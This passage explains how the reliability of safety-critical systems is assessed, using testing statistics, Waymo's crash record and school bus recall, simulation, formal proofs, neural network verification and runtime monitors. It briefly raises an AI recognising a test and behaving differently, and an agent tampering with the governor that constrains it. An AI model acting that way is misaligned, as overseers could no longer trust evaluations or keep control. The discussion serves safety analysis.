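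All these figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, n cases with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate.

### One failure in a billion hours

Most office work needs only hundreds or thousands of test cases, but some machines have to be far more reliable. Engineers have often asked that software capable of bringing down an aircraft fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit. With 1,000 units running at once, the test would still take about 340 years.

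*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 computers on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year.

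Engineers can fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but this can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But the last few faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The projection also assumes that the trend continues at failure rates too low for anyone to check.

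### Deaths on the road

Fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

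That is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, because uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of events. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles if they were 20% safer and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer.

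Improvements in less serious events take much less driving to show because those events are more common. Showing the same 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic because they are based on a known, fixed human rate. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

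The arithmetic still holds, but the assumed fleet of 100 cars is out of date. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and official mileage estimates in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police.

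On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injury or death, and its figures imply three of these crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

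The reduction varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and even a perfect driver can't do much about a car approaching too fast from behind.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but others can check it because the company publishes the underlying data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Independent researchers at IIHS used a different method and found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. They first had to discard duplicate reports and judge which of the remaining incidents a person would have reported to the police (only 22%). They could not do the same for Waymo's competitors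 because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same city streets. The comparison includes little driving in snow, because it rarely snows in these cities, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also can't compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles those drivers drive.

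Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to make one. At the 2013 average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could not quite rule out a death rate as high as the average. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles to do so. The low number of serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but that is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones.

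Direct evidence may come fairly soon if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, a test over about 580 million miles that allowed no more than two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they are safer than the 2013 average. Waymo drove about 170 million miles in the year to June 2026, so at that pace it would need roughly two more years. Showing a small improvement would still take decades.

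### The school bus fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but no collisions.

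The crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. Mileage is also the wrong measure of how much experience the cars had with stopped school buses. If a car met one every 5,000 miles, it would meet only 200 in a million miles. Even if it handled all 200 correctly, its failure rate could still be 1.5%.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by accident investigators at the NTSB, also reports that five other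 vehicles passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one while a student was crossing the street.

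It is hard to say whether human drivers do better. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year and that officials blamed human drivers for the vast majority, but Austin also has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, made a rough estimate that allowed for this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He thought Waymo's record at school buses might be ten times worse than that of human drivers.

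A proper comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, and for the software version each car was running at the time of each incident.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose a company tests its eye software on 10,000 photographs, 100 from each of 100 clinics, and finds no errors. If the software's success depended entirely on the clinic's camera, the company would really have run 100 trials, and the limit would be 3% instead of 0.03%. Usually the cases in a group are only partly alike. Statisticians then estimate the effective number of trials as

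n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. With ρ at only 0.1, the 10,000 photographs are worth about 920 independent ones. In the same way, putting one question to a language model 100 times tests its consistency on that question and very little else.

The test cases must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 0.1% of trips by day and 5% by night. If 90% of its test trips are by day, it will fail on about 0.6% of them. If the owner then uses it equally by day and night, it will fail on about 2.6%. Testing it on more day trips would make the wrong estimate look more precise. The owner can correct the estimate by calculating the day and night rates separately and weighting them by actual use, but only if the test included enough night trips.

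IDA, an American research institute that advises the Defense Department, points out that normal testing cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to decide. Sometimes a condition that testing missed also causes many failures together. Years of train service at Norwich Road had not included the combination of new wheels and leaf film, and once both were present, the danger affected one train after another.

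Another problem is that software updates can introduce faults that earlier testing could not have found. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, a month before the release that caused the school bus fault.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers commonly do this with safety technology, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. The pooled miles are a reasonable basis for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but they are weaker evidence about next month's software.

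The size of the gap depends on the kind of failure. If a release stays in use for six weeks, Waymo's fleet drives about 20 million miles with it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious decline in the cars' driving would soon be visible. But human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths, too few for a meaningful death rate for any single release. An assessor could also count miles driven under an old release, treating each as, say, a tenth of a mile under the new one. But the right fraction depends on what the engineers changed, and the assessor can't learn that from the mileage.

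### Simulation

Computer testing allows many more trials than road testing, but how much this helps depends on how often the real system has to decide. Butler and Finelli considered a test that takes a tenth of a second per decision. For a system that decides once a day, testing to the flight requirement would take about 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten inputs a second, so their test would run no faster than real life and would take more than a million years.

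The level crossing at Hixon is a good candidate for simulation. Showing that it closes late for no more than one train in ten million would require watching 30 million trains, which would take over 3,000 years. Engineers could test a software controller on that many simulated approaches in 35 days if each took a tenth of a second to run.

The new assumption is that the simulation is realistic. If a share u of real situations differ from anything in the simulator, and the system might fail in all of them, then n clean simulated trials show only that

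p ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u.

With a billion trials, the first term is about three in a billion. But if one real situation in a million is missing from the simulator, the limit is about one in a million, and another billion trials will hardly change it. The Norwich Road controller would have passed every trial in a simulator without fallen leaves.

Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes before its cars have driven enough miles to measure their fatality rate directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars would not repeat many fatal human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because the reconstructed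 crashes all came from human driving.

### Deliberately hard cases

Testers can also choose difficult conditions on purpose. Suppose 1% of a car's trips are in fog. In 10,000 trips chosen at random, only about 100 will be foggy, so even if the car completes them all safely, the upper limit on its failure rate in fog is 3%. If testers instead stage 3,000 trips in fog and the car completes them all safely, the upper limit is 0.1%.

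If the car fails only in fog, the 3,000 staged fog trips put an upper limit on its overall failure rate of 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000. The limit from the 10,000 random trips is three in 10,000. But the lower limit depends on knowing how common fog is and being right that fog is the only source of danger. If the car also fails in low sun, the staged trips won't show it.

A company could have learned more from 3,000 staged encounters with a stopped school bus than from many millions of ordinary miles. But someone would first have had to think of school buses, and to keep each car waiting long enough for its software to determine that the car was in the way. Since people choose hard cases from what they already worry about, some random testing is still necessary to find the cases they haven't thought of.

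### Prior evidence

People usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have inspected it, or used a similar one for years. A Bayesian calculation combines their earlier beliefs with the test result.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a payment program contains a certain fault, which would cause an error in one case in 1,000. The program then handles 3,000 cases correctly. If the fault were there, a record that good would have only a 5% chance. The probability that the fault is there falls to

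(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.55%.

If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of an error in the next case is then about five or six in a million. The rule of three, applied to the same 3,000 cases, gives an upper limit of one in 1,000. The difference comes almost entirely from the inspector's initial opinion. An inspector who started at 50% would finish with a probability of nearly 5%, and one who never thought of a second fault would have left it out of the calculation.

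Starting without an opinion doesn't solve the problem. If every failure rate λ seems equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

If a system runs for ten years without failing, that record alone justifies only even odds that it will run for another ten without failing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concluded that people can claim only relatively modest levels of reliability on scientific grounds. To claim much more than the test supports, they need strong evidence from before the test, and they have to justify that evidence too.

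### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a car has two independent ways of detecting a pedestrian, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. Both should then miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. Confirming that combined rate directly would take 300 million trials, but confirming the detectors' individual miss rates takes only 30,000 per detector.

This works if the detectors fail for unrelated reasons. Heavy rain might blind both at once, and then the true rate of double failures could be close to one in 10,000. Testing each detector alone would not show whether they tend to fail together.

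Even software written by separate teams has a similar problem. Engineers sometimes have three teams write the same program and let the majority decide, hoping that two versions will almost never fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, perhaps because people tend to go wrong at the same difficult points.

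Testing the combined system might not reveal in time that its versions' failures are related. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

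Parts that work properly on their own can also produce a fault together. Keeping out of a bus's way and predicting its next move are both sensible, but together they sent the car past children at a stopped school bus. In the January incident, the car stopped and its software sent the right query to a person, who answered it incorrectly, so a test of the software alone would have missed the failure.

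For the most demanding jobs, Butler and Finelli thought engineers had to either accept a much less strict reliability requirement or give up trying to show by experiment that a system meets the strict one.

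## Can correct behaviour be proved instead of tested?

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, which avoids the enormous numbers of trials that Butler and Finelli calculated. Suppose a shop's program refunds either the amount a customer claims or £20, whichever is smaller. The shop could test 1,000 claims, and if no refund exceeded £20, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But someone reading the program could prove that no refund ever exceeds £20, because the smaller of two numbers is never more than either of them. This proof covers every possible claim, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

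Engineers call this kind of proof formal verification. They build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, then prove that no case in the model violates the specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a model of the environment as one of the three inputs to a typical formal verification.

Proof can work for large programs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core that controls everything else on the computer). Its developers checked it mathematically against a specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But ordinary software runs on a machine with fixed, known rules, whereas a robot's designers know only part of the environment it will work in.

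### Checking every choice

In model checking, a program explores every situation that a model can reach. Suppose a model of a level crossing has a train that is absent, approaching or on the crossing, and barriers that are up or down. That makes six combinations, and the specification forbids one, a train on the crossing with the barriers up. The model checker starts with no train and the barriers up, works out every combination that could come next, and repeats this for each new combination until it finds no more. If it never reaches the forbidden combination, the crossing is safe for every sequence of events in the model. Otherwise, the model checker prints the sequence that led there, and engineers can use this counterexample to find the fault.

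A model checker would have found the fault at Norwich Road only if the model allowed the train's signal to disappear while the train was still approaching. The checker would then soon have found the sequence in which the timer runs out, the barriers rise and the train arrives. If the engineers had assumed that the equipment always detects a train, the same controller would have passed.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues apply model checking to the part of a system that makes high-level decisions. In the designs they study, one component handles continuous control, such as keeping an aircraft level, and another decides what to do next. The decision-making component is a symbolic program, meaning that people wrote its rules explicitly. It stores goals, plans for reaching them, and "beliefs", which are statements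 it currently treats as true.

Nobody can model everything that might happen to an aircraft, so Dennis and colleagues check a different property. The traditional safety property is

□¬bad,

which means that at every future moment, nothing bad is happening. They replace it with

□B¬bad,

where B stands for "the agent believes". They therefore prove something about the agent's choices, given its information, and leave the accuracy of that information to a separate analysis.

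To prove that the decision-maker behaves correctly, engineers list every report that the sensors could send it, and a checker tries all the combinations. Some reports may be false, but the proof covers what the decision-maker will do with any of them. The method can also check the actual program instead of a simplified copy, which is much slower but avoids errors made in creating the copy.

The group used this method on a program for flying an unmanned aircraft and checked it against three of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots also follow. One rule requires two aircraft approaching each other head-on to each turn right. In the version for the checker, whenever the program believes that something is approaching head-on, it must also believe that the aircraft is heading right. A failed proof can be useful too. While trying to prove that a satellite would always return to its path after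 a fault, the group found that a badly timed message could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects that this approach proves only that the agent has good intentions. Jilk imagines a machine with an inner component that always outputs "good", meaning that it intends a good action. This component would be easy to prove correct, but the proof would be worthless because the rest of the machine determines what happens.

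The objection is partly right. A proof that an aircraft turns right when its software registers another ahead is of little use if its camera misses one aircraft in ten. But the proof removes one source of failure, so testers can concentrate on the camera. Jilk accepts that the approach can be useful for a system in a narrow, regulated domain.

In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and neural networks only for jobs that people can't easily reduce to rules, such as recognising objects. The rest of the system should stop a network's mistakes from spreading.

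### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training. It consists of many small units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and outputs zero if the total is negative. Here is a network with two neurons and one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

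h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output y must never exceed 1.2. Testing alone can't prove this, because x has infinitely many possible values. But each neuron's range is easy to calculate. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Their sum is therefore at most 1.5.

This limit is correct but too loose to prove the specification. It allows for both neurons reaching their highest values together, which can't happen, because h₁ is highest when x is 1 and h₂ is highest when x is 0. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 solves the problem:

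| Range of x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every x is in one of the two halves, so y is never more than 1 and the network meets its specification. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the input x = 1 would have been a counterexample.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid splitting by using straight lines as limits. In this network, h₁ is never more than x, and h₂ is never more than 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding these limits shows that y is at most 0.5 + 0.5x, which is never more than 1. This works better than using separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ because both limits depend on the same x. The best verifiers combine straight-line limits with splitting.

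The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. Each neuron is either at zero or above it, so 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers avoid most of this work by ruling out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks therefore usually rely on methods that never approve a faulty network but may fail to approve a good one.

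The field's classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers produced 45 small neural networks to give its advice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks, each of which has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy, four for all 45 networks and six for one network each, which makes 186 proofs to attempt. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each proof.

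Eleven teams took part in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams for 2025. The winning verifier in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Size is only part of the difficulty. An image generator had up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs could vary. The organisers of the benchmark for image-classifying transformers, a type of network also used in language models, had to cut the networks to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. These small transformers classified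 only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Many of the proofs also cover only small changes to one example. A typical proof shows that a network will give a photograph the same label if no colour value in it changes by more than 2/255 of the full range. One network in the competition classified 85% of its test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove that it would withstand such changes for only 60%. For another 14%, the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Even a successful proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from behind, because its colour values would differ by far more than the proof allows.

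Verifiers are themselves programs and can be wrong, so the competition includes 100 artificial problems with known answers to catch mistakes. One unfinished verifier gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a last-minute bug, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume that a network calculates exactly, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can differ from the proof. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce written proofs of their results.

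Language models are much harder to verify because their inputs can be almost anything. GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces of text, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only try inputs might have to try every one. To prove something about all the inputs, people have to restrict them to a set with a regular structure, such as texts that fit a certain pattern.

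*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to verify GPT-2 itself, which has 124 million parameters. The researchers asked whether small changes to the numbers representing a text could change the model's next word. For changes of one size, their method certified 40% of 50 samples. With a smaller safety margin, it certified 54%, but some of its results were wrong. The larger margin produced no wrong results in their tests, but this doesn't prove that it never would.

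### Proving the monitor instead

A runtime monitor can sometimes remove the need to prove anything about the complicated part of a system. The monitor is a simpler component that watches the running system and switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to cross a limit. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft works like this. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to pull up, the computer takes over, levels the wings and climbs. The check doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same monitor could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

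A short proof can establish a distance from which a car can brake and still avoid a stationary obstacle. Suppose the car can't go faster than 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), and its brakes act at once and reduce its speed by at least 8 metres a second every second. It then needs at most 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.

The monitor measures the distance to the obstacle ten times a second and applies the brakes if it is 27 metres or less. If the distance is greater, the car can travel at most 2 metres before the next check, which leaves more than 25 metres, enough to stop. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so a car that starts more than 27 metres away will never hit the obstacle.

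This proof doesn't depend on how the driving software works. It would still hold if the software had billions of parameters and changed every night, as long as the software couldn't interfere with the monitor or the brakes.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the general condition. If S is the set of known safe states and EB is the emergency braking manoeuvre, engineers have to prove that

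EB(S) ⊆ S.

This means that braking from any safe state always leads to another safe state.

The monitor can fail if its information or assumptions are wrong. On a wet road, the brakes might reduce the car's speed by only 4 metres a second every second. The car would need 50 metres to stop, and if it started braking 27 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at about 30 miles an hour. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. Rueß and Burton mention that lens flare can distort a camera's picture and that manhole covers can produce false radar reflections. If the monitor needs a neural network to recognise obstacles, engineers have to verify that network after all.

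Jilk proposes a similar monitor for AI agents, called a "deontological governor". It receives the agent's past perceptions and actions and its proposed next action, and allows that action only if it follows the rules. Once engineers have verified the governor, they don't have to verify it again when the agent learns something. But they do have to revise the rules if the agent gets a new sensor or a new way to act, and the rules must stop the agent from tampering with the governor.

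A governor also needs a safe action to fall back on. Jilk calls a set of rules "viable" if, whatever happens, an agent that has followed them so far has at least one permitted action left. A car on a quiet street can usually stop, but a plane's fallback has to keep it flying. An insulin pump may have no action that stays safe for long without good measurements, because too much insulin and too little can both kill the patient. If a program that pays benefits stops whenever it is uncertain, some families will miss rent payments.

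Sometimes a safe action exists but the monitor starts it too late. At Hixon, a train at full speed was already too close to stop when it set off the barriers, so a monitor that waited for the barriers before checking the road could not have prevented the collision. Rueß and Burton add that traditional safety engineering relies on handing control back to a responsible person. With an autonomous system, that person may not be there or may not have time to understand the problem.

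### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no automatic procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The common claim that nobody can verify a program's behaviour has this theorem behind it.

The shop's refund limit shows why. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever refund more than £20. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then refunds £1,000 if P finishes. The new program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program would finish. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

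Jilk extends the result to agents. An agent's history is a sequence of actions and perceptions, and a set of rules divides all possible histories into good and bad ones. If the rules are viable and forbid something, no automatic procedure can decide for every possible agent whether it will always follow them.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every agent, but it's still possible to prove something about a particular one. Suppose the shop puts the £1,000 program behind a filter that refuses any refund over £20. The combined program keeps to the limit whether P finishes or not, and anyone can prove this without knowing what P does. Engineers can also keep a program small enough to check completely, as with the model of the level crossing. Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this helps little in practice, since even 1,000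 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

Pessimists about AI accept this distinction. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI, but agrees that they can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. Jilk thinks that proofs about particular agents are possible but extremely laborious. Developers need a new proof each time they change the program, and if the agent learns, the proof has to cover everything it might perceive.

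### The specification and the world

A correct proof can still mislead people about a system. A proof that the lights at Hixon always started on time would have shown only that they met a poor specification. The model used in a proof can also be wrong, as a model of Norwich Road would be if it assumed that the equipment always detects a train. Luckcuck calls the difference between a model and real conditions the "reality gap" and considers the system's surroundings arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying it.

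The specification gets harder to write as the job gets broader. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". The rule could list weapons, poisons and other methods of killing, but the list would never be complete. It could instead forbid the system from causing a person's death, but then "cause" would need a definition. If a delivery robot blocks a pavement and a pedestrian steps into the road and is hit by a car, it is unclear whether the robot caused the accident.

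### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend mathematical guarantees to much more capable AI. Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

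The verifier could produce a complete proof of safety or an upper limit on the probability of harm. No one would need to understand how the AI works, as long as the verifier could establish that the AI's actions were safe.

Some researchers argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems, because the conditions of use change over time and an AI might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

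Dalrymple and colleagues rank both world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the weakest option is to have no explicit model, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3 of 5. For specifications, level 3 of 7 is a set of handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define, and level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation.

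They also explain how to allow for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second would reach 10,000 in about 17 minutes. The car might be much safer than that, but this calculation couldn't show it.

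Proving that a chatbot behaves correctly is harder still. To prove that it never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying that would take a reliable way to read its beliefs from its internal workings.

Critics think the world model would require more than science can provide. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, software would struggle to get data about the starting conditions that was accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one class of proposals about biology would need something like a thousand years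 of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them accurate. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build an accurate world model. This is less convincing, because the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a world model used to prove safety has to account for every way the AI could cause harm.

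A supporter of provable safety who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* agreed with most of its specific criticisms but not with its conclusion. The supporter expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, which would make proofs more necessary, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas described here, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began with £59 million and aimed to develop quantitative safety guarantees. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries.

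In late 2025 the programme moved away from one of its planned areas of research to put more effort into its mathematical tools. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It says the programme's central mission is still to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI.

ARIA (2025) gives the speed of change in AI as one reason, because researchers can try ideas and learn from the results much faster in information technology. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had also shown that formal verification can make software more secure. The new applications are a sensible place to start, since engineers can describe a program or a chip much more completely than a city street. But success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can guarantee the safety of an AI system that deals with the public.

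### Cheaper proofs

Machine-checked proofs became much easier to produce in 2026 because AI systems can now write them. Such a proof sets out every step in a form that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm. People have to trust the checker, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a neural network verifier in two months. It came second of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, scoring less than 3% below the winner in the main track. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results from it.

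Cheaper proofs should help most with software that people already know how to specify. In 2016, Jilk thought that proving every new version would be very burdensome without a breakthrough in proof methods. If an AI can produce a proof overnight, a company could require a new one before each update. It could also verify systems that were previously too expensive to verify, including many runtime monitors and the rules that limit what an agent may do.

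The gain is smaller for large neural networks. An AI may find better ways to split a problem, but it can't prove a property that the network doesn't have, and some true properties may have no short proof. People may have to redesign the network or narrow its inputs before a proof becomes practical.

Specifications remain hard to write even when proofs take less work. To rule out the school bus fault in its cars, Waymo might want a proof that a car never passes a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. A verifier would need a definition of a school bus in terms of the numbers from the cameras, and nobody can write one that covers every angle, kind of weather and partly hidden bus. Engineers could prove that the car stops whenever its software identifies such a bus, but they would still have to test how often the software identifies one that is there.

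A proof checker can't check whether the statement being proved is the one people needed. "No refund exceeds £20" and "no customer receives more than £20" look similar, but a program that pays the same customer ten times can satisfy the first and violate the second. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone who understands the job still has to read the statement. Reading it may take longer than producing the proof, especially if the specification runs to hundreds of pages.

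AI can help people find cases that a specification overlooks. For Michigan's unemployment system, it might have identified the case of a claimant who never sees the questionnaire. But the agency would still have had to decide whether silence was evidence of fraud. If it had kept treating silence as evidence, an AI could have proved that the program followed that rule, but the program would still have accused innocent people.

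## Must anyone understand how the system works inside?

A lawyer could have found the fault in Michigan's unemployment system by reading its rules, but a trained neural network has no such rules. One common design for classifying images contains 6,963,081 numbers set by training, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network calls one X-ray healthy and another diseased. Engineers call such a system a black box. They call a system interpretable if people can follow how it reaches its output.

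People disagree about whether verifying a system requires understanding how it works inside. Some think a good record of correct decisions is enough. Others think a system can make correct decisions for bad reasons, and that someone has to look inside to find out whether it does.

### The case for relying on the record

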